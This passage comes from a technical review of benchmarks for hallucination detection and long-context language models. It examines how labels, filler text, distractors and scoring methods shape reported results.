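The sentence-based detectors flag nearly every summary. If half of the government-report summaries are faithful, an accuracy of 0.509 means that MiniCheck passes only about 2% of the faithful ones. Emery and colleagues suspect that broken links between pronouns and names cause some of the false alarms, and the rule that every sentence must pass probably adds more.

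The other two detectors' high scores are less impressive than they look, because few of these errors are natural. The researchers made hallucinated summaries by pairing human-written summaries with unrelated documents. A detector can reject such a pair because the topics differ, which is much easier than finding one wrong detail in a summary of the right document. They also added ten irrelevant chunks to the source of each faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones. This makes the faithful examples harder to verify, but a detector could also use the irrelevant text as a cue to tell the two groups apart. *HalluMix* is decent evidence that sentence-based detectors raise too many false alarms on long outputs, but not that whole-output detectors catch realistic errors in them.

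The sources may not be very long either. The average "document" in the summarisation part has 439 tokens, but this may be the length of one chunk, because the benchmark stores each source as a list of chunks.

### Labels that a model supplies

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to label which outputs are hallucinated. To measure how this affects results, Chen and colleagues scored other detectors on TRIVIA+ against both human labels and labels from their language model judge. The two sets of labels matched 74.9% of the time.

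| Detector | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on the judge's labels | F1 on human labels | F1 on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in the prompt | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.663 | 0.708 |

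The first two detectors appear to make almost no mistakes because they are variants of the judge that produced the labels. They make the same mistakes as the judge, so those mistakes are scored as correct. SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate of the four on human labels, but it is far less accurate than the two variants on the judge's labels.

F1 rises for the other two detectors as well, but their accuracy falls. The judge labels about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the human labels, and a larger share of answers labeled hallucinated raises F1 by itself. The real benefit of model-made labels goes to detectors closely related to the judge, although F1 alone could suggest that every detector benefits.

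Labels made by models are now common, even in extensions of human-labelled data. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, so *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from three newer models and uses Qwen2.5-32B to mark the hallucinated spans. These labels err mainly by marking too much text as hallucinated. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark of answers generated from retrieved text whose human labels are detailed enough to test models that label individual tokens. For its second test set, *CORTEX* takes sentence labels from GPT-4o and counts every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated.

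### Errors that annotators missed

Human labels can also be wrong. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, but errors that both annotators missed count as agreement.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round of annotation on 408 RAGTruth responses that raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The second round probably applied a stricter standard as well as catching missed errors, since the original annotators surely didn't miss nine errors in ten. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels on 2,675 responses. A language model disagreed with the original label on 1,546 of them, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. The revised labels include 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals.

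On the revised labels, LettuceDetect has a precision of 0.907 but a recall of only 0.545. It was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to ignore the kinds of error that the annotators left unmarked. The same doubt applies to other good results on the original labels. *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil et al., 2025) reports an F1 of 0.83 for a detector that combines retrieval with a 512-token entailment model. This detector matches those trained on RAGTruth, but its F1 doesn't measure how many unmarked errors it would find.

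The revised labels aren't neutral either, because the researchers reviewed only labels that the language model disagreed with, and the detector they were testing also relies on a prompted language model. But they checked 70 of the unreviewed cases and found more than 98% of them correct.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a similar experience with summaries of news articles, even though the articles were short enough for an annotator to reread in a minute or two. They asked a language model to propose as many errors as it could, and checked each proposal themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent, 128 contained an error. They also removed 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a proposed error was real.

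### Readers of whole books

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) extended human labelling to whole books by hiring people who had already read them. Fourteen readers covered 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens. Nearly all the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and a reader labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.

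Readers rated 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus as faithful, and between 69% and 78% of those by the other four models. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events (32%) or the state of a character or relationship (39%). Refuting half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary of the novel *Yellowface* has a mother confront the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. According to the reader, that confrontation never happens, but no single passage shows that it doesn't.

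Kim and colleagues then tested whether models could replace the readers. They used 723 claims about seven of the books, and 69 of those claims were unfaithful. The table gives F1 for finding the unfaithful claims. Flagging every claim would give an F1 of 0.17.

| Judge | Text supplied with the claim | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 0.249 |
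| GPT-4 Turbo | The reader's own quotations | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.582 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that none of these is reliable enough to replace a reader. That is fair, but Claude 3 Opus's F1 of 0.582 is better than it looks, because fewer than one claim in ten is unfaithful. If the overall scores pool all 723 claims, the model caught about 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 31 of the 654 faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.77. The judge had the same balanced accuracy on TRIVIA+, but the sources here are some forty times as long.

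The book judge had an advantage because it checked one claim at a time and because Kim and colleagues left out partly supported claims, which they considered too subjective. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that detection collapses at book length. Both judges are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The readers' own quotations may have given poor results because a quotation that is enough for someone who has read the book often isn't enough for anyone else, since it uses pronouns or depends on earlier chapters. Readers also found it hard to cite evidence for broad claims. One said that the right citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

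### Why long sources have the fewest human labels

*FABLES* cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim. Each reader was paid $200 and took about 11 hours to label five summaries of a book. The price doesn't cover time spent reading the books, which the readers had already read for pleasure. Kim and colleagues considered it infeasible to pay people to read whole books just to label summaries.

This limits which sources researchers can use, because many people read new novels for fun but hardly anyone reads merger agreements or full medical records for fun. Of the 26 books, 25 are fiction. Famous older books also have plenty of readers, but a model may know their plots from training and could then judge a claim without using the source.

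Checking the labels is even harder. TRIVIA+ used up to six annotators per sentence, but checking the labels for a recent book requires a second person who has read it. Kim and colleagues found a second reader for only two of the 26 books. The two readers agreed on 91% of 115 claims, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62. The labels for each of the other 24 books depend on one person's reading and memory.

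The sources that people have labelled also leave a wide gap in length. The average TRIVIA+ source has about 2,300 tokens and the longest about 23,500, while the shortest book in *FABLES* has nearly 50,000. *LongNovel* covers the range between them, but largely with planted errors and model-made labels. None of these benchmarks has a comparable set of human-labelled natural errors for long reports, contracts, case files or technical documents.

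Having a model propose errors for people to check worked well on short news articles. At book length, this method would find only errors that the model can already detect, so the benchmark would leave out the errors that the model misses, which matter most for testing it.

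## How multi-task long-context benchmarks are built

A judge model can check a summary against a novel only if it can use the whole novel, and a large context window doesn't guarantee that. Most long-context models can find a single fact hidden in a long text (a "needle in a haystack"), so researchers have built benchmarks that combine several harder tasks. They have to decide which abilities to test, where to get the texts, how to control length, how to score answers, and how to stop models from answering from memory.

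*BAMBOO* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) consists of tests about newly published documents, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate nearly all of its test material. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mostly adapts existing datasets and extends them to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models tested in these papers date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores below are better evidence about the benchmarks than about current models.

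### Which abilities to test

Dong and colleagues chose five tasks and built two or three datasets for most of them:

| Task | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PaperQA, MeetingQA, AltQA | Answer questions about research papers, committee meetings or Wikipedia articles |
| Hallucination detection | SenHallu, AbsHallu | Decide whether a statement fits a research paper |
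| Text sorting | ShowsSort, ReportSumSort | Put shuffled pieces of a TV transcript, or summaries of parts of a report, in order |
| Language modelling | ShowsPred, MeetingPred | Name the speaker of the last line in a transcript |
| Code completion | PrivateEval | Finish a program using the documentation of an unfamiliar library |

RULER has four categories of tasks: retrieval, tracing, aggregation, and question answering. The retrieval tasks are harder versions of the needle test. The tracing task stands in for following a person who goes by several names in a text, and the aggregation tasks stand in for summarising. The question answering tasks are ordinary ones with irrelevant paragraphs added. Yen and colleagues built HELMET because they think earlier benchmarks cover too few real applications. Its seven categories include citing sources, ranking search results, and learning to classify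 from examples in the prompt.

Adding tasks lets a benchmark measure more abilities, but many readers look only at the average score, which depends on how many tests each ability gets. Of RULER's 13 standard tests, eight are retrieval, two aggregation, two question answering and one tracing. Llama-3.1-8B averages 87.4 out of 100 at 32K tokens, with 99.6 on retrieval and 54.1 on aggregation. Weighting the four categories equally would lower its average to 79.6.

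A model can also fail a long-context task for reasons unrelated to length. To check for this, Dong and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the passages that contained the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 74% on the longer meeting transcripts and from 75% to 76% on the longer papers. The gain was larger for code, from 22% to 32%. They conclude that weak reasoning and coding caused most of the errors, and trouble finding the evidence caused relatively few. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by picking tasks that most models already handled well at 4K tokens. A drop in accuracy on longer inputs is then more likely to come from length, but tasks that easy don't resemble much real work.

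### Which texts to use

The early suites used mostly real documents. ZeroSCROLLS has ten tasks, such as summarisation and questions about long documents, and gives models no worked examples. L-Eval uses data that people filtered by hand. LongBench is bilingual and mixes in some synthetic tasks. Inputs in these three suites average only about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, according to Hsieh and colleagues. InfiniteBench later used inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, and LongBench v2 switched entirely to multiple-choice questions.

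Real documents are the most convincing test material, but someone has to read them to write the questions. Dong and colleagues had annotators write the questions for PaperQA and MeetingQA, reword anything copied from the text, and make most answers depend on several paragraphs. Each dataset has only 100 questions at each length, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of more than eight points either way, and many of the differences between models on these datasets could be noise.

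Generated text removes that limit. In RULER's tracing task, a program builds an example as follows:

1. It picks a random number and assigns it to a variable: `VAR X1 = 48213`.
2. It writes four more lines, each of which copies the variable before it: `VAR X2 = X1`, `VAR X3 = X2`, `VAR X4 = X3`, `VAR X5 = X4`.
3. It scatters these five lines through filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue."
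4. It repeats the filler until the text reaches the required length.
5. It puts a solved example at the front and, at the end, a request for every variable whose value is 48213.

The right answer is X1, X2, X3, X4 and X5, and no human has to read the text to find it. The program can generate thousands of such examples of any length.

However, the standard version of this task probably doesn't require tracing. It has only one chain, so every variable scattered through the filler belongs in the answer. The scoring checks whether the right names appear in the output and doesn't penalise extra ones, so a model could get full marks by listing every variable it finds. Adding a second chain as a distractor wouldn't fix this unless the scoring also penalised wrong names.

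The retrieval tasks hide sentences that give a "special magic number" for some word. The harder versions add three distractors, fill the haystack with distractors, use 32-digit codes in place of numbers, or require four answers at once. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B, a model with a 200K window, was almost perfect on the plain version but lost about 40 points at 256K tokens when distractors filled the haystack.

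There are two aggregation tasks, and they differ in how much of the text a model needs. In the first, the model has to name the three most frequent made-up words. In a text of *N* words, the *k*-th most frequent word appears about

*N* × *k*^(−α) / ζ(α)

times, where ζ is the zeta function. Hsieh and colleagues set α to 2, which makes ζ(α) about 1.645, and replaced the most frequent word with dots that the model has to ignore. In a text of 10,000 words, the three correct words appear about 1,520, 675 and 380 times, and the next one 243 times. These proportions stay the same as the text grows, so a model could usually get the answer from a tenth of a long text.

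The other aggregation task is harder to shortcut. Ten common words appear 30 times each, and all other words appear three times each. Lengthening the list adds only rare words, so the occurrences the model has to collect are further apart.

### Turning short problems into long ones

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongReason*, combine realistic questions with adjustable length by starting from short reasoning problems:

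1. Annotators collect problems from the internet, and a language model rewords them.
2. GPT-4 splits each problem into background information and a final question. It repeats a few key phrases in both, such as "Jack's father's age", so that the question still clearly refers to the background.
3. GPT-4 writes a separate passage for each piece of information in the background.
4. A program puts these passages at random positions among unrelated ones from a large text collection called the Pile. A language model has already rewritten the unrelated passages to make their style more similar.

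After each of the two GPT-4 steps, GPT-4 checks that the problem still means the same thing, with up to five attempts. More than 99% of problems passed the first check and about 95% passed the second. The resulting 794 multiple-choice questions cover reading comprehension, logic and mathematics, and need 4.5 reasoning steps on average.

This benchmark can be built without anyone reading a long text, and its questions require more reasoning than a needle test. One weakness is that GPT-4 checks its own work, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The filler is also unrelated to the problem, so a model asked about Jack's father can ignore any passage about something else. That would be harder in a novel, which may mention Jack's father in every chapter.

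Ling and colleagues asked the same questions in their original form, with the expanded passages but no filler, and then with increasing amounts of filler. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | Original | Expanded, no filler | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 85.6 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
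| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 48.3 |

GPT-4o lost 17 points between the original questions and the longest versions, but it had already lost 13 of them by 8K tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost nothing between 8K and 128K. For these two models, most of the difficulty came from spreading the information over several passages and adding even a little filler. Only Llama-3.1-70B dropped sharply at the longer lengths. A benchmark that reported only the 128K scores would make all three models appear to handle length poorly.

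### How to set the length

The simplest method is to sort documents by length. Dong and colleagues put inputs of up to 4,000 tokens in one group and inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 in another, with 1,502 examples in each. The average lengths are 3,152 and 7,500 tokens, so the average input in the "16K" group is less than half of 16,000 tokens long. The two groups also contain different documents and questions. ChatGLM2, a small open model, answered 52% of the MeetingQA questions correctly in the shorter group and 65% in the longer one. Presumably the longer meetings had easier questions, or the difference was due to chance.

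Padding a fixed task with extra text, as PHANTOM does, gives much better control. Hsieh and colleagues tested each model at six lengths from 4K to 128K and reported an "effective length", the longest at which its average score exceeded 85.6, the score of an older model, Llama-2-7B, at 4K. GPT-4 had a claimed window of 128K but an effective length of 64K. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, though, and can exaggerate small differences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.7 at 64K, 0.9 points below the cut-off, so its effective length is 32K when a slightly lower cut-off would have made it 64K.

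The choice of padding also matters. For its question-answering tests, RULER mixes the relevant paragraph with random paragraphs from the same dataset. Yen and colleagues used a search system to find passages that resemble the question but don't contain the answer, which is closer to what a real search tool returns. For most of these datasets, they also placed the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions, because models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

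Yen and colleagues shorten a novel to the required length by cutting text from the end, because padding it would change the story. The table shows what grows with length in each of HELMET's categories and how GPT-4o scored at the shortest and longest settings.

| Category | What grows with length | GPT-4o at 8K | GPT-4o at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Filler or distractors | 100.0 | 99.9 |
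| Questions with retrieved passages | Passages without the answer | 73.9 | 70.2 |
| Answers with citations | Retrieved passages | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Ranking passages | Passages to rank | 86.9 | 50.0 |
| Learning from examples | Labelled examples | 82.6 | 86.3 |
| Questions about long documents | Amount of the document left in | 41.8 | 59.3 |
| Summarisation | Amount of the document left in | 28.3 | 43.2 |

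GPT-4o's overall average barely changed between 8K and 128K, from 65.5 to 64.8, because large gains and losses cancelled out. At 8K, it had to answer questions about a novel after seeing only the opening chapters, so its low score there reflects missing information rather than poor reading. A higher score at 128K in question answering or summarisation therefore doesn't show that a model handles length well, since even a model that uses long texts badly could improve with the extra information. Even at 128K, more than half of the novels in the summarisation set lose their endings, because their median length is about 154K tokens, so the reference summary may describe events that the model never saw.

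The drop in ranking performance from 86.9 to 50.0 combines the effects of longer text and more passages to compare. Users of a search tool would care about both, but a researcher measuring the effect of length alone would need to keep the number of passages fixed.

### How to score the answers

Multiple-choice questions and short answers are easy to score because a program can compare the output with the key, but the program must also be able to recognise the answer. Dong and colleagues count any answer in the wrong format as wrong. Claude 2 scored 0% at naming the last speaker in the longer meetings, where picking a random speaker from the transcript would score 8%. Almost certainly, it could identify some of the speakers but did not give their names in the required format. Similarly, Mistral Large 2 scored zero at 128K in LongReason because it returned empty answers.

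Penalising a model for failing to follow instructions is defensible, because following them is part of being useful. Yen and colleagues take this view of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often left out citations or rankings and sometimes refused to answer because of copyright concerns. But readers will probably take the score as a measure of long-context ability alone.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change a model's score. When Yen and colleagues added two worked examples, GPT-4o's score on questions about novels rose from 29.8 to 48.6 at 128K. That dataset's scoring rewards word overlap with a short reference answer, so the examples probably taught the model to answer briefly. On InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.2 with the original prompts and scoring code and 42.0 with HELMET's, a gap larger than most differences between models.

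Long answers are harder to score. The older suites mostly use ROUGE, which measures word overlap. On summaries of legal cases at 128K tokens, ROUGE gave GPT-4o 23.8 and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B 22.0. One Mistral model's summary of a novel repeated the same sentence hundreds of times and still scored 12.3. L-Eval instead has a language model choose the better of two outputs, but this method ignores the reference answers and always needs a second model to compare against.

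Yen and colleagues use GPT-4o to score a model's summary against a reference summary. GPT-4o breaks the reference into key points, then counts how many of them the model's summary contains (recall) and how many of the model's sentences the reference supports (precision). The final score is the F1 of the two, or 0 if the model's summary is incoherent or repetitive.

One example in the grading prompts concerns a lawsuit over curfews in Los Angeles and San Bernardino during the 2020 protests. The reference has seven key points. The summary under test contains four of them, including the free-speech argument and the dismissal of the case, so recall is 4/7. The points it omits include the claim about religious establishment. Three of the summary's four sentences have support, so precision is 3/4, and the score is 0.65. With this method, GPT-4o scores 53.5 on the legal summaries and Llama-3.2-1B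 scores 15.1, a far more believable gap than the one ROUGE gives.

To validate the method, Yen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's decisions with human ones and calculated Cohen's kappa. Kappa for recall was 0.76 on novels and 0.72 on legal cases, and for precision it was 0.91 and 0.83. These are good results, but the recall check used only ten summaries per dataset and five key points per summary. With 50 decisions per dataset, the true kappa for recall on novels could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. Most disagreements involved partly supported points, where GPT-4o was more lenient than the humans.

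This precision score is a poor measure of hallucination because GPT-4o compares the summary with the reference and never sees the source. If a model correctly mentions a minor character whom the reference leaves out, the sentence may count against it. The prompt also tells GPT-4o to accept a sentence whose main facts match even if the reference doesn't mention some of its dates or names, so an invented date could pass. A high score means that a summary resembles what an expert wrote, but someone still has to check it against the source.

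### BAMBOO's hallucination tasks

BAMBOO is unusual in testing hallucination detection directly. Dong and colleagues had ChatGPT introduce errors into correct statements about research papers by changing a few words or inserting a made-up sentence. The model under test must decide whether the paper entails or contradicts each statement. Neither label fits a claim the paper doesn't mention, and many of the inserted sentences must be claims of this kind.

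The table gives F1 for the longer group of papers. Random guessing has a precision of 0.50 in the paper's results, so half of the statements must be correct. Given that share, precision and recall are also enough to calculate balanced accuracy.

| Model | SenHallu: F1 | SenHallu: balanced accuracy | AbsHallu: F1 | AbsHallu: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.802 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.62 |
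| ChatGPT-16k | 0.767 | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna | 0.702 | 0.61 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| ChatGLM2 | 0.692 | 0.55 | 0.667 | 0.51 |
| LongChat | 0.669 | 0.51 | 0.669 | 0.51 |
| The same answer every time | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

A program that always gives the positive answer would get an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the 0.50 that Dong and colleagues list for random guessing. LongChat's precision of 0.503 and recall of 1.00 mean that it gave that answer for about 199 of the 200 statements. On AbsHallu, none of the three open models did noticeably better than chance. They score between 0.66 and 0.70 on both datasets at both lengths.

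The paper attributes the low precision to models missing hallucinations, so "positive" here must mean that the statement is correct. These models accepted almost every statement, and even Claude 2 accepted about 48 of the 100 statements with planted errors in SenHallu. Part of the reason may be the wording of the task, since a model that takes "contradicts" literally could reasonably accept an invented sentence that the source paper doesn't mention.

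There is also little evidence that these tasks measure how well models use long texts. Dong and colleagues gave a short-context version of ChatGPT only the first 3,000 tokens, about half of an average input. F1 fell from 0.767 to 0.741 on SenHallu and from 0.714 to 0.700 on AbsHallu. These scores were too close to the floor to fall very far, but the same cut lowered accuracy on PaperQA from 75% to 64%.

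### How to keep out memorised answers

To avoid texts in models' training data, Dong and colleagues took BAMBOO's papers, reports and transcripts only from 2023. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have included them. Claude 2's ran into early 2023, so some overlap is possible. Later models may have been trained on both the documents and the published benchmark, so a high score on BAMBOO today would be hard to interpret.

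Changing the facts in a text is a longer-lasting way to keep models from answering from memory. AltQA uses old Wikipedia articles and replaces the answer, always a number, with a different number everywhere it appears. A model that relies on memory gives the original number and gets no credit. HELMET uses novels from InfiniteBench in which the characters have been renamed. Its classification tasks replace labels such as "location" with arbitrary numbers, so the model has to learn what each number means from the examples.

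Altering a document can make it contradict itself, for example if the year of someone's birth changes but their age at death does not, and a model may detect the contradiction. Swapping the names in a famous novel also leaves the plot recognizable. But AltQA has an advantage over fresh documents for studying hallucination. Its correct answers match the document but are false in the real world, so the test shows whether a model relies on the document or on prior knowledge.

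Randomly generated content is the safest option because a model can't have memorised it. A model's prior knowledge can still interfere, though. On RULER's common-words task, Mistral-7B sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but weren't the most common words in the list. RULER's question-answering tests are less safe because they use two well-known public datasets that are probably in many models' training data.

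A direct way to check for memorised answers is to ask the questions without the documents. Hsieh and colleagues did this with Yi-34B. As they added irrelevant paragraphs, the model's accuracy fell towards its score with no documents, and some of its wrong answers matched those it gave from memory. Without that comparison, its remaining accuracy at long lengths would have looked like evidence that it was still using the text.

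## Controlled experiments on what synthetic tasks measure

Many models can find a fact (the "needle") hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, but perhaps only because the fact is easy to spot. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced the NoCha claims, argues that a needle is easier to retrieve when it has no connection to the surrounding text. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of a synthetic task at a time, such as the wording of the needle or the kind of filler, and measuring how the score changes.

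### Biographies hidden among biographies

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of text for the needle and the haystack. In its benchmark, LongBioBench, a program invents people and writes a short biography of each, with a birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work. In the simplest version, every sentence follows a fixed template and repeats the person's full name. The question is about one person, and everyone else's biographies are the haystack. A biography takes about 105 tokens, so a 2,000-token input describes about 15 people and a 128,000-token input about 1,250.

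| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Give one fact about one person |
| Multi-standard | Give 2, 5 or 10 facts about as many people, with credit only if all are right |
| Paraphrase | Give one fact when the wording of the biographies varies |
| Pronoun | Give one fact from a first-person biography that states the name only once |
| Calculation | Subtract one person's age from another's |
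| Rank | Put 2 or 5 people in order of age |
| Multi-hop | Follow a link such as "born in the same place as" another person |
| Two-diff | Find any two people whose ages differ by a given number |

Two more tasks cover citing sources and declining to answer. Yang and colleagues tested 15 open models and three GPT models at six input lengths from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 800 questions per test. Three models scored above 85% on the lookup tasks (the first four in the table), but the best score on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%. Nearly all scores fell as the input grew.

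Yang and colleagues also checked that the tasks are solvable when the text is short. At 2,000 tokens, almost every model was nearly perfect on every task except two-diff, so most of the errors on longer texts come from the added length. To check that the tasks can't be solved without the text, they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the standard questions without the biographies. Both models failed, as expected, since the people are invented. But this check covers only two models and one task, and the result can't hold for ranking two people by age, where a guess is right half the time.

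Two-diff was hard even at 2,000 tokens, and no model scored above 30% at 128,000. The difficulty seems to lie in planning the search, because a shortage of evidence can't explain the low scores. If ages are spread evenly over 52 years, about two pairs among 13 people will be 18 years apart, as will about 23,000 pairs among the 1,348 people in the longest inputs. A model could ignore nearly all of the text in those inputs and still find a pair among the first few dozen people.

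### What makes a needle easy to find

The usual needle tests, including RULER's, ask models to find numbers hidden in long text. On LongBioBench, InternLM3-8B, ProLong-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did best at finding birth dates. Some models also did better at subtracting two ages than at reporting two facts, even though subtracting requires finding both ages first. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the subtraction prompts included two worked examples and the reporting prompts had none. Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version built for longer inputs, found all types of fact about equally well, so the advantage of numbers depends on the model.

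To test whether a needle is easier to find when it doesn't match the surrounding text, Yang and colleagues moved the relevant biographies into a haystack of essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored lower on the original benchmark than on the essay version, by 7.9% when the task required a single fact and by 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks that required more facts at once. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use the mismatch as a shortcut, especially when the task is hard.

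Some of that widening gap comes from the scoring. If a model is 7.9% less likely to find each fact, and its errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.921¹⁰ ≈ 56% less likely to find all ten. The larger of the two gaps exceeds 56%, so the scoring doesn't explain all of it.

A bigger problem is that the experiment changes two things at once. An essay haystack makes the biography look out of place, but it also removes every competing fact. Only one sentence in the essay haystack mentions anyone's hobby, while a full-length haystack of biographies has over a thousand such sentences. These distractors could account for the entire gap.

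Distractors certainly reduce accuracy. In another experiment with the same model, Yang and colleagues kept the length fixed and varied how often the other biographies included the kind of fact in question. Accuracy fell sharply as these facts became more common. A haystack of biographies with almost no competing facts is still coherent, so comparing it with the essays would show the effect of coherence alone, but they didn't report that comparison.

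### Needles that share no words with the question

A needle can also be easy to find because the question repeats its words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this clue. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must answer which character has been to Dresden. To do so, it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The haystack is made of book passages.

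Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models that claim context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. It had linked the opera house to Dresden almost perfectly in short texts, so that extra step can't fully explain the drop. The task became much easier when the researchers restored the shared words. Scores fell further when they added a sentence that repeated a word from the question without answering it.

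The NoLiMa needle still stands out, since nothing else in the haystack is about Yuki or the opera house. If models found needles simply by noticing the odd sentence, removing the words shared by the question and the needle would have made little difference. Matching words therefore seems to be a large part of how these models pass the ordinary test.

A model might also name the right character by luck. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to guard against this by requiring the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question. It also adds a second needle, which in one version contradicts real-world facts, so a model that relies on its own knowledge is likely to answer incorrectly.

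### Distractors from a search engine

In practice, a search tool often chooses what goes into a model's context, and the distractors are whatever it wrongly ranks highly. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, built the HaystackCraft benchmark to reflect this. It has 500 questions about English Wikipedia, some of which require combining up to four articles. For each question, they put the necessary articles into the context and filled the rest with the highest-ranked other articles, to a total length of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Changing the search method changes only the distractors and the order of the articles.

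All 12 models did worse as the context grew. For 11 of them, distractors from a search by meaning were harder at larger context sizes than those from BM25, a standard keyword search. A hybrid of the two found the necessary articles more reliably than either, but its distractors were not consistently harder. Re-ranking the results by the links between Wikipedia articles helped nearly every model, and raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by up to 44%.

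Li and colleagues attribute that gain to milder distractors. But the articles in this experiment appeared in ranked order, so better ranking also moved the necessary articles nearer the front. Li and colleagues tested the effect of order separately by comparing ranked order with random shuffles. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1M models did better with ranked order, and the benefit grew with context length, while some other models did worse. For some models, part of the gain from re-ranking may therefore come from the articles' position.

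### Separating length from reasoning

A long problem can be hard because it is long or because it takes many steps. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) control length and number of steps separately. Their program builds arithmetic problems as a network of quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo, and counts the operations needed to reach the answer. To lengthen a problem without changing that count, it adds quantities that depend on the original ones but aren't needed for the answer. These look just like the relevant quantities.

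The score is the sum of a model's accuracy, in per cent, on problems with 2, 3, 4 and more operations. A model that solved every problem with up to 20 operations and none with more would score about 1,900. The table averages scores over three types of problem.

| Model | No filler | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
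| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |

Of the five models, DeepSeek-V3 scores highest without filler and lowest at 32K. Skill at the arithmetic is different from the ability to do it in a long text, and a single score at 32K would mix the two. The design doesn't separate the effects of length and distraction, though, because every added sentence is also a distractor.

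Zhou and colleagues also used a search tool to test whether filler is too easy to recognise. On RULER's variable-tracing task with 8,192 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% with the full text. With at most 2,048 tokens selected by the search tool, it still scored 82.4%, or 98.4% with a more interactive version of the tool. On Zhou and colleagues' own problems, the search tool couldn't separate relevant sentences from filler, and the model scored far higher with the full text. Any test-maker could easily run this check. If a simple search can discard three-quarters of a text with little loss in score, the task measures little of a model's ability to use a long context.

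### Decoys in a list of random words

GSM-∞ stops at 32,000 tokens, and its long-context results cover only older models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests more recent models on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. In the basic task, the model has to search a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters for the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. A second version uses the words of real documents, with up to 365,000 tokens. The decoys are runs of words that would be in alphabetical order if two of the words were swapped. The table shows accuracy in per cent with high reasoning effort and at most 16,000 tokens of output.

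| Text and task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, find the ordered run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| The same, but asked for the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight decoys close to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, find the ordered run | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Eight scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Eight decoys close to the target | 93 | 68 | 56 |

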